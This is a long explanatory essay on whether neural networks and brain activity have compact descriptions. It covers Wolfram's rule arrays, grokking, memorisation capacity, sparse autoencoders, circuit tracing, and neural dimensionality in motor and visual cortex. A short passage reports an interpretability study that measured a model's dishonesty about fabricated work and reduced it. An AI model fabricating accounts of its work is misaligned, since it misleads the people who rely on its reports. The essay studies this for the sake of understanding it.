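Wolfram doubts that trained networks generally have explanations like these. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he trained a series of increasingly simple systems. He began with an ordinary network of about 100 weights and biases, then connected each neuron to only two others, and finally replaced numbers with black and white cells.

A rule array runs like a cellular automaton, except that every position in every row can follow a different rule. In one version, each position follows either Rule 4 or Rule 146. Training changes the rule at one randomly chosen position, runs the array again and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. Wolfram first trained arrays to make the pattern grown from a single black cell last exactly 50 steps. Training easily found many such arrays, and a different sequence of random changes usually led to a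 different one.

A simple solution to this task is to fill the array with Rule 4, which keeps a lone black cell black, and put a single Rule 146, which turns it white, in the black cell's path at the step when the pattern should end. Wolfram points out that random changes don't normally lead to this solution. The arrays they produce usually generate complicated patterns that disappear at the right time for no evident reason.

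He found much the same when he used 50,000 random changes to train arrays to compute a function with jumps, and when he trained arrays to compute logical functions of three inputs. For the functions that define Rules 30 and 110, he also built arrays by hand from a logical formula. These were easy to understand but considerably larger than the trained arrays. The smallest possible arrays, like the trained ones, had no obvious structure. The shortest description of a mechanism may therefore not help anyone understand it.

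Wolfram concludes that training searches among the complicated things simple programs do and keeps whatever happens to fit the goal, rather than building mechanisms step by step. He compares this to building a wall from stones found lying around. No theory explains the wall's pattern, because it only reflects which stones were available. He expects most of the computations that training selects to be irreducible, and thinks irreducibility makes them easier to find because it provides enough randomness to keep the search from getting stuck. In his view, a system that people could understand would have to be reducible and would lose much of its power. He accepts that trained systems must contain pockets of reducibility, but he isn't sure these would reveal anything about how the systems process information.

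### Does the task decide?

Wolfram's conclusion goes well beyond what his experiments show. He judged the arrays mainly by looking at them, which is unreliable, as Rule 90 shows. Nanda and colleagues found much of their network's structure by breaking its weights down into waves, and Wolfram reports no comparable attempt to decode his arrays. His examples are also too small to show that a compact description is impossible. The 50-step task has only one starting row, so a single run of the array proves that it works. A logical function of three inputs can be described completely by a table of eight bits. Irreducibility also concerns how work grows as a process runs longer, which is hard to apply to an array with a fixed number of rows.

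Still, he is clearly right about some tasks. Suppose someone filled in the table's 12,769 entries at random instead of by modular addition. Each entry could be any of 113 numbers, so the table would contain about 87,000 bits of information. It would almost certainly have no description much shorter than that. A network that reproduced the table perfectly would need a description almost as long, because anyone could use that description to write out the table. Training on 30 per cent of the entries would not help the network predict the others.

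Some tasks between these extremes have a rule but no convenient algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studies transformers trained on other kinds of modular arithmetic and notes that these are harder to analyze exactly, partly because some operations have no known analytical solution. Multiplication produces a different pattern of waves in the weights than addition does.

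The task sets a minimum length for any complete description of a network that performs it, but it doesn't determine how close a network comes to that minimum. For Wolfram's 50-step arrays, a simple solution existed, but training usually missed it. His method didn't favor simple arrays, because it also kept changes that made no difference to the result. When he instead started from an array with the same rule everywhere and chose the best available change at every step, training found a very orderly solution to this kind of task. This second method quickly got stuck on the function with jumps.

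The modular addition network shows the effect of training even more clearly. For roughly its first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the training pairs and did not use the five waves. It then built the wave algorithm gradually over the next 8,000 passes, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy rose suddenly only when the network lost what it had memorised, a delayed improvement called grokking. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update and so favours solutions that need only small weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks never generalised, so the same network, trained on the same pairs, would have remained closer to a table of 3,830 memorised answers than to a formula.

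The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but they contradict Wolfram's suggestion that training ends up using irreducible processes even for very simple problems, since some networks solve modular addition with a few waves. He may still be right about the networks that Zhong and colleagues couldn't explain, or about tasks such as recognising a cat, where nobody knows how short a complete description could be.

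## How much of a large language model can a compact description capture?

The networks that researchers have explained most fully have a few hundred thousand weights and do one task. A large language model has billions of weights and does many thousands of tasks. A compact description of one could describe its weights, which are a fixed list of numbers, its activity, which is everything it computes from those weights as it processes a particular text, or its behaviour, which is the text it produces.

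### Small changes to a large network

Early evidence that the weights might have a compact description came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a new task. Normally every weight can change separately. Some researchers instead picked a small number of random directions, each a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights, and trained only how far to move along each one. They called the smallest number of directions that gives nearly full performance the task's intrinsic dimension. Around 2020, they found that the intrinsic dimension of some language tasks was only a few hundred, in models with hundreds of millions of weights.

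Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in 2021, turned a related idea into a standard tool. Engineers freeze each large weight matrix and add a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 17 million entries. A rank-8 correction to it needs only 65,536 numbers, split between a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix.

These results show only that a change to a model can have a short description; the model itself may not. A few hundred numbers are enough to redirect abilities that the frozen weights already provide, but a correction that has to store new information soon runs out of capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained such corrections on random sequences and measured a capacity of about 2 bits per trainable number for one 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the true capacity may be higher. At that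 rate, the 65,536 numbers above could store about 16 kilobytes.

### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of whole networks in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, a token takes 11 bits to record and a sequence takes 704. The sequences have no patterns to learn, so a network can only predict them by memorising them. The better it predicts a sequence, the fewer bits someone with the network needs to write the sequence down. If 4 bits are enough, the network must be storing the other 700.

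Morris and colleagues then added sequences until the total stopped growing. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter across networks with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. This is a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

Each weight in these networks was a 16-bit number. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. This helps explain why engineers can compress models by rounding their weights. Morris and colleagues note that language models can keep much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per parameter. But a network that stores 3.6 bits of random data per parameter would lose some of that data if compressed that far, because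 there are fewer possible files of the smaller size than datasets the network might have memorised.

Engineers can also compress a network by deleting weights, but the percentage saved is smaller than the percentage of weights deleted, because a complete description has to give the position of each remaining weight as well as its value. If one weight in a thousand remains, the positions alone take about 11 bits per remaining weight.

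Other experiments give different capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from training on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter for its own transformers on random labels. In all these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the bits per parameter depend on the network, the data and the training.

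### Why facts set a minimum length

Suppose a model can give the dates of birth of a million people born in the same century. A century has about 36,525 days, so one date takes about 15 bits to record and a million dates take about 1.9 megabytes. Because names don't determine dates of birth, any description that lets a reader work out all the model's answers must contain those 1.9 megabytes or refer to a list that does. The same reasoning ruled out a short description of a network that reproduces a random table of sums.

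This minimum applies to a complete description of the model's answers. The model's method for looking up a date could still have a short description, just as a librarian can explain how a catalogue works without reciting its entries.

Nobody knows the minimum for a real language model. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth the size of that text. It can't have memorised most of the text, which means much of its performance must come from patterns that apply to many texts.

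Morris and colleagues also found that networks memorise particular passages until they run out of capacity. As the training data grows further, they memorise less and rely more on general patterns. A network trained on more text may still need just as long a description, because the study counted information as memorised only if a reference network, trained on much more text, lacked it. A famous person's date of birth would therefore count as general knowledge, although it is just as arbitrary as an unknown person's. Such facts are also very numerous. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

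### Rewriting activity as features

A model's activity on any one sentence might have a much shorter description than its weights, because only a little of what the model stores is relevant to that sentence. At each token, every layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B passes on a list of about 3,600 numbers, which are hard to interpret individually. A common explanation is that networks represent each concept as a pattern across many of the numbers, and represent far more concepts than there are numbers. The patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition, but they interfere little as long as only a few are active at once.

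A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate these patterns. It has a dictionary of, for example, 16,000 patterns, called features. For each token, it selects about 60 features, gives each a strength and adds them to reconstruct the original list. Training adjusts the dictionary so that a few features reconstruct the list as accurately as possible. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

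This replaces 3,600 numbers per token with about 60 features and their strengths. But the dictionary takes nearly 60 million numbers for a single layer, so the full description is not short, even though few of its variables are active at any moment.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict its error, the part of the activity it misses, from the original list using fixed weighted sums. These sums predicted about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent for different autoencoders, so the error is not all random noise. Engels and colleagues think the predictable part includes features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, which a larger dictionary might add.

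The other part of the error is a bigger problem because, in the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, with the number of active features held fixed. A better method for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed this part. Allowing more active features reduced it, but also made the description less compact.

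Engels and colleagues suspect that this remaining error has a different structure, which a sum of a few features can't represent. The evidence is fairly weak. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, it left 59 per cent of the variation unexplained for the unpredictable part and 54 per cent for the predictable part. When researchers replace the original activity with the reconstruction and let the rest of the model run, the model's predictions get worse, and both parts of the error contribute to this roughly in proportion to their size.

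### Tracing the steps behind an answer

Features show which concepts are active but not how the model gets from one to the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with a more readable substitute made of features. This let them graph how earlier features influenced later features and the final answer for a given prompt.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of that work, reports that the largest readable substitute chose the same next token as the original model on 50 per cent of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs reveal a model's steps only partially. They also did not show how the model's attention was computed, so they couldn't explain why it drew information from one word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later extended the method to cover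 this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

Each graph covers one prompt, so describing a skill requires combining many graphs. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) tried this on a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It traced a circuit, meaning the parts of the network that produce the answer, for each prompt in three language models. The circuits changed with the structure of the prompt, so no single circuit covered the task, but they fell into a small number of groups. A description of this skill therefore needs several cases, but not one for every prompt.

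### Training networks to be easier to describe

Another approach is to train a less tangled network from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

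Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks that predicted code equally well. To check each circuit, they froze every part of the network outside it at that part's average value, and the network could still do the task. It did much worse when they froze only the circuit's parts.

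One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 for a nested list with two open brackets and 0.1 for a flat list with one, so the circuit closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the circuit should wrongly close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues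 confirmed that the network makes this error on longer lists, as do dense networks of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues' explanation predicted an error that they hadn't used to find it, which is good evidence that they understood the mechanism. But they worked through only three circuits by hand, chose them because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse networks are also very inefficient to train and run. The researchers think these networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have begun training sparse networks to imitate existing dense ones, but the results are preliminary.

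*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that the same is not true of dense models.

### A small part of the activity with large effects

A description can miss most of a model's activity and still capture what matters for some tasks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activity in Anthropic's Claude models that makes particular words more likely. They calculated how a small change in each layer's activity would affect the chance of every token in the vocabulary, immediately or later in the text. They then averaged the results over a thousand texts to get one pattern of activity for each token.

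In the middle layers, about 25 of these patterns were typically active at once. Together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activity, but they had large effects on the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

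They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part made up of these patterns and the rest. The first part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, adjusted to the same strength, did so in 5 per cent.

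The patterns matter much more for some tasks than for others. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest patterns at each position across a range of layers. This hardly affected the model's ability to classify a text's sentiment or answer multiple-choice questions. But when they used the widest range of layers, its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the currency of the country a city is in. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses another experiment, in which swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify a Spanish passage as French, although it kept writing in Spanish.

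How much variation a description explains is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. A list of 25 words can reveal an intermediate step in the model's reasoning, but it can't explain how the model writes grammatical Spanish.

The lists are also limited to concepts that match a single token, and they don't show how those concepts relate to one another, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. Some lists make no sense to human readers, and Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will depend on the patterns. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He writes in the commentary that he expects the method to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and give false positives.

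### Average behaviour and exceptions

Some facts about a model's behaviour need very little description, as long as they concern averages. Morris and colleagues studied attempts to guess whether a particular passage was in a model's training data. They fitted a formula with three constants that predicts how well such guesses work from the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of its training data. They then tested it on two larger models, using a score on which random guessing gets about 0.5:

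| Predicted score | Model with 124 million parameters | Model with 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The formula works well at both ends and less well in the middle, but it doesn't predict which passages someone could identify. For many purposes, individual cases matter more than the average. For example, a model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of conversations could still do serious harm in the rest.

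### The dispute over bottom-up explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability. A central objection is that an explanation short enough for people to grasp has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They also doubt that anyone could reduce a model with terabytes of weights to a paragraph. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

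Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. They think the record doesn't justify this optimism. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that did one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

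Storage capacity supports their argument about length. A terabyte of 16-bit weights is 500 billion parameters, which could store 225 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each. If facts take up even a small fraction of that, no paragraph could describe the model completely. But an explanation can be useful without being complete or fitting in one person's memory. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare understanding AI models to biology. Biologists can't describe a cell in a paragraph either, but they understand many of its mechanisms well enough to treat diseases.

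The bracket circuit partly answers the argument about exceptions, because a short explanation of its mechanism revealed an unusual case in which the network fails. But the circuit comes from a small network trained to be readable, and nobody has shown that short explanations would reveal failures as well in the most capable models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. The two approaches have become less distinct since they wrote. The patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found also spread across many neurons and can be used in much the same way. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted. Its average dishonesty score on a test about fabricated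 work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although it wasn't reflecting aloud during the test. Removing the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

That result is strong evidence that partial descriptions can help people understand and change a model's behaviour. But a partial description can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the part of the model it leaves out. So Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is much stronger against using interpretability to guarantee a model's safety than against using it to find particular problems.

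### Irreducibility, quantity or immature methods?

Some critics of interpretability argue that, because of computational irreducibility, the only way to find out what an AI system will do is to run it. This is plausible for a system that acts for a long time in a changing environment, because each action can depend on the results of earlier ones. But irreducibility doesn't explain why researchers struggle to describe how a model produces a single token. The model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, which anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run quickly. The difficulty is finding a description of this computation that people can understand, rather than a faster way to predict the token.

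A complete description of a model has to be long because the model stores so many facts. That doesn't explain the 16-fold difference between circuits in sparse and dense networks well, since both networks predict code equally well and closing a string requires almost no stored knowledge. Dense networks may contain equally simple mechanisms that current methods can't isolate, or ordinary training may spread a simple job over many connections because nothing penalises it for doing so. Better methods might isolate the simple mechanisms in the first case, but in the second the network itself would have to change.

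Researchers could test the effect of quantity by training networks of the same size on the same skills but with different numbers of invented facts. If sparse autoencoders left more of the activity unexplained in the networks with more facts, quantity would be at least part of the cause. To test the methods, researchers could build networks by hand from known features and circuits, then hide the features by making them overlap. If an autoencoder left the same kind of persistent error in these networks, the autoencoder would be the cause. If it recovered the known features but still failed on trained networks, the trained networks would probably lack the structure the method assumes.

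If a model's reasoning is irreducible, predicting its answers should take more computation as the reasoning gets longer. To test this, researchers could give a model problems that take it 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and train a small network to predict each final answer from the model's activity before the reasoning begins. If a network of fixed size did equally well at all three lengths, those answers would lie in a pocket of reducibility. If its accuracy fell to chance as the reasoning got longer, the cause might be irreducibility, or the network might have missed a shortcut. Researchers would therefore need to include problems with known shortcuts and check that the network finds them.

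## Is brain activity low-dimensional?

Neuroscientists often find that a few strong patterns account for much of the activity in a large group of neurons. The rest may involve thousands of weaker patterns, and there is now fairly good evidence that many of these are signal rather than noise. The number of patterns researchers need depends on how many neurons they record, what the animal is doing and how much of the activity they want to cover.

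### How to count dimensions

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. We can describe the activity of 100 neurons at one moment as a list of 100 firing rates, or as a point in a space with 100 dimensions. Many neurons' firing rates rise and fall together, so the point usually stays in a smaller part of the space instead of moving through all of it, as it would if the neurons varied independently.

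Principal component analysis can measure the dimensionality of neural activity. It finds the direction in which the activity varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction at right angles to the earlier ones that holds most of the remaining variance. Suppose two neurons vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.9. The first component is their shared rise and fall, which holds 95 per cent of the variance, and the second is the difference between them, which holds the other 5 per cent. The dimensionality is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) gives 80 per cent as a common choice. At that threshold the pair of neurons has one dimension, but at 99 per cent it has two.

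Noise can inflate the number of dimensions measured. A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and if this variation is independent in each neuron, it adds variance in every direction. Ten thousand neurons with no signal would appear to have thousands of dimensions. Researchers can correct for this by showing every picture twice. They find the components from one set of responses and measure how much of the variation along each component recurs in the other set. This form of cross-validation works because noise doesn't repeat, but it also discards real signals unrelated to the pictures, such as activity that reflects hunger. When there is no stimulus to repeat, researchers can divide the neurons into two groups and count only the patterns that the groups share.

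Counting principal components can also overstate how many variables the neurons represent, because each component is a straight direction. Jazayeri and Ostojic distinguish the embedding dimension, the number of straight directions the activity occupies, from the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent variables needed to specify it. A circle has an embedding dimension of two but an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle specifies any point on it.

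The difference can be much larger. Suppose 36 neurons track the direction of a mouse's head, and each fires only when the head points into its own 10-degree slice. The angle of the head determines which neuron fires, so one number describes the activity of all 36. But each slice has a separate pattern of activity, so if the mouse faces every way equally often, there are 35 equally strong principal components, and it takes 28 of them to account for 80 per cent of the variance. Real head-direction neurons respond over wider, overlapping ranges. In one experiment that Jazayeri and Ostojic describe, their activity traced a twisted ring, with an intrinsic dimension of one and a much larger embedding dimension. In another, activity in two areas involved in navigation had an intrinsic dimension of about three, and two of the three dimensions matched the mouse's position.

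The brain may have a use for the extra straight dimensions. Suppose one neuron signals a light, another signals a tone, and the animal must act when exactly one of them is present. A third neuron that compares a weighted sum of these signals with a threshold can't detect this, because if each signal alone pushes the sum over the threshold, both together will too. It can detect it if it also receives input from a neuron that fires only when both are present, because light + tone − 2 × both equals 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. The activity then has three straight dimensions but still represents only two variables. Jazayeri and Ostojic warn that too many dimensions can make it harder to generalise to new situations. They also say that there is no direct evidence yet that brain areas communicate through separate weighted sums.

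### Reaching movements

The best-known evidence that brain activity is low-dimensional comes from the motor cortex, which helps control movement. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron may fire, pause and fire again during a single reach, and its activity while a monkey prepares to move barely predicts its activity during the movement.

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues looked for order in the whole population of neurons. They analysed recordings of 469 single neurons from four monkeys and 364 signals from implanted electrode arrays. Some of these signals combined the activity of several neurons. The nine data sets each covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach, and the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over many repetitions. They then kept the six strongest principal components and searched them for a plane in which the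 activity rotates.

The rule they fitted was ẋ = *M*x, where x lists the six values, ẋ is their rate of change and *M* is a matrix that can only rotate x. In a single plane, it becomes

ẋ₁ = −*ω*x₂ and ẋ₂ = *ω*x₁,

which makes the point (x₁, x₂) circle the origin at a constant speed set by *ω*. A pendulum does much the same if we plot its position against its velocity. During the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the population rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even when the monkey moved its arm in opposite directions. The activity at the end of preparation set the starting point, and what followed was reasonably predictable from it.

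For that fifth of a second, this description is compact in every sense. The rule is short, a formula gives the later state directly, and there are only two variables. However, the plane accounted for only 28 per cent of the variance on average. Two or three such planes, with four or six variables, together accounted for 50 to 70 per cent. The researchers chose the limit of six components, and they described the data as high-dimensional.

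Churchland and colleagues also showed that rotations could produce movements that aren't rhythmic. They added together one fast and one slow rotation, changed only their sizes and starting points from reach to reach, and matched the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The close match makes it plausible that the motor cortex works this way but doesn't prove it.

Others doubt that the rotations reveal much about the motor cortex. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* reanalysed the same data and found that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak activity in a consistent order. If some neurons peak early and others peak late, a graph of the early group's activity against the late group's will curve round, whatever else the neurons are doing. A simple simulation that had such an order, but no other realistic feature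 of the motor cortex, also produced rotations. Churchland and colleagues had checked that rotations were absent from shuffled data, from muscle recordings and from simulated neurons tuned to the speed and direction of the hand. These checks make it unlikely that the method finds rotations in everything, but they don't show that the rotations reflect more than a consistent firing order. Researchers have since found that rotations are weak or absent in the motor cortex when monkeys grasp objects.

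The case for few dimensions doesn't depend on rotations. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2017) argued that the motor cortex generates movement by varying the strength of a small number of shared activity patterns, called neural modes, over time. The space these modes span is called a neural manifold. If the modes are a real feature of the brain, they should persist across tasks. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) found that they largely did across several wrist and reach-to-grasp tasks.

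The answer differs between neighbouring brain areas. Suppose activity has ten dimensions in each of three tasks. Pooling the data gives ten dimensions if the tasks all use the same ten, but thirty if they use entirely separate ones. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* made this kind of comparison and found that the manifold changed substantially between tasks in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, but not in the primary motor cortex or the area that receives touch signals. A count from one task may therefore describe the primary motor cortex quite well but miss much of what the premotor cortex can do.

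### Simple tasks limit the count

When a monkey only reaches in eight directions, its brain activity has little opportunity to vary. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, expressed this concern as a theorem. They defined a task's complexity as the number of clearly different activity patterns that could appear during it, given that activity changes smoothly as the task changes.

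A reaching task has two parameters, the angle of the reach and the time since it began. If activity patterns stay similar over about 90 degrees and about 100 milliseconds, a full circle covers about 4 different patterns and a 600-millisecond reach covers about 6, so the complexity is roughly 4 × 6 = 24. By the theorem, the average activity can't have more than about 24 dimensions, whether researchers record 100 neurons or a million.

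Gao and Ganguli confirmed that neural activity in monkeys reaching in eight directions was low-dimensional because the task was simple. They think the same is likely true in a wide variety of experiments. If they are right, many reports of low-dimensional brain activity mostly reflect the simplicity of the tasks.

The same theory also describes how a small recording relates to the rest of the brain. If the activity doesn't line up with particular neurons, the number of neurons needed for an accurate picture grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity. Raising the complexity from 24 to 240 would require about 1.7 times as many neurons, as long as the number of task parameters stayed the same. A small sample can therefore accurately represent the activity during a simple task, but it can't show what the same neurons would do in a richer one.

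Averaging over trials simplifies the picture further, because it removes anything that differs between repetitions. Gao and Ganguli estimated when researchers can do without averaging. For activity with *K* dimensions, they need more than *K* neurons and more than *K* trials, and the signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by the square root of neurons × trials must exceed *K*. With 20 dimensions and a ratio of 0.1, neurons × trials must exceed 40,000, so a recording of 100 neurons would need more than 400 trials.

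### Thousands of dimensions in the visual cortex

Natural images vary far more than reaching movements. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing natural images. They repeated the images to separate signal from noise. The *n*th principal component of the signal had about 1/*n* as much variance as the first.

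A 1/*n* spectrum has no natural cutoff, so whether brain activity looks low-dimensional or high-dimensional depends on the threshold. Over 10,000 dimensions, the total variance is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.79. The first ten terms add up to 2.93, so ten dimensions hold 30 per cent of the variance. Reaching half takes 75 dimensions, 80 per cent takes about 1,410, and 90 per cent takes about 3,760.

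The number of pictures also limits how many dimensions a study can find. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that the same kind of recording gave about 30 dimensions when mice saw 32 pictures and about 1,000 when they saw 2,800. Since 32 average responses can differ in at most 31 directions, the first figure is close to the maximum possible. For the same reason, an experiment with 2,800 pictures can't show whether a 1/*n* spectrum continues to the ten-thousandth dimension.

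Stringer and colleagues also explained why the variance might fall at this rate. If it fell much more slowly, a tiny change in a picture could cause a large change in the response. They proved that for pictures that vary in *d* independent ways, the variance must fall faster than 1/*n* raised to the power 1 + 2/*d* for the code to be smooth. Natural images vary in many ways, so the limit is close to 1/*n*. Striped patterns that differ only in their angle vary in one way, so the limit is 1/*n*³. At that rate, the first dimension would hold 83 per cent of the variance. In their experiments, the variance fell faster for simpler pictures, as the theory predicts. The 1/*n* spectrum remained when they removed the statistical regularities of natural images, so those regularities don't explain it.

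Other species show a similar pattern. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to one in the macaque visual cortex, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that studies of the human visual cortex have focused too much on the leading dimensions.

But the exact shape of the spectrum is in dispute. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* applied new statistical methods to the mouse data and found that two power laws fit better than one. The later components shrink faster than 1/*n*, so the early ones hold a larger share of the signal than Stringer and colleagues estimated. This would lower the figure of 3,760 dimensions considerably, but not to a handful.

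### Does the count keep growing with more neurons?

Most recordings include only a tiny fraction of an animal's neurons, so it matters whether dimensionality levels off as recordings get larger. In small recordings, it tends to keep growing. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that dimensionality grew in proportion to the number of neurons recorded in the sensory cortex of rats. It grew faster between trials than while the rats were responding to a stimulus, which suggests that experiments with stimuli may understate dimensionality. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (Williamson, Cowley and colleagues, 2016) found that larger samples of neurons from the macaque visual cortex had more shared dimensions, while the percentage of each neuron's variance that was shared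 stayed about the same.

Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University has since recorded a million neurons across the mouse cortex while the mice ran or groomed as they liked. The number of dimensions that the researchers could distinguish from noise kept rising with the number of neurons. Sixteen dimensions related to the mice's behaviour held about half of the variance, and thousands of others held the rest. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90 per cent of the dimensions had no connection to spontaneous movements or sensory input. Vaziri doesn't know what they are for, but he suggests internal states such as hunger or motivation.

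These results are compatible with a low-dimensional description of behaviour. Telling whether the mouse is running may take only a few of the sixteen strong dimensions. The 90 per cent figure is a share of dimensions rather than of activity, and each weak dimension holds very little variance. The figure also depends on which movements the cameras could detect. But it is hard to dismiss half of the reliable activity as unimportant just because nobody has found a use for it.

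Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*. They analysed 26 sessions, with 125 to 520 neurons each, from the visual cortex of mice facing a blank grey screen, and estimated that dimensionality levels off by the time a recording includes a few thousand neurons.

They measured it with the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components. Ten equally strong components give a ratio of 10. If one component holds 91 per cent of the variance and nine others hold 1 per cent each, the ratio is only 1.2. For *N* neurons, the ratio equals

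*N* / (1 + *v*² + (*N* − 1)(*m*² + *s*²)),

where *v* measures how unequal the neurons' variances are, *m* is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and *s* is the spread of those covariances, all relative to the average variance. As *N* grows, the ratio approaches 1/(*m*² + *s*²).

So correlations too weak to notice in any one pair can limit the dimensionality of a whole network's activity. Suppose the covariances average zero but typically differ from zero by 0.1, and *v* is 1. The participation ratio is then 33 for 100 neurons, 83 for 1,000 and 98 for 10,000, and it can never exceed 100. In the recordings, the spread of the covariances mattered far more than their average, and Dahmen and colleagues trace this spread to strong connections among neurons in the same area. In recordings of up to 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex, their estimates from 275 neurons agreed well with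 the measured values.

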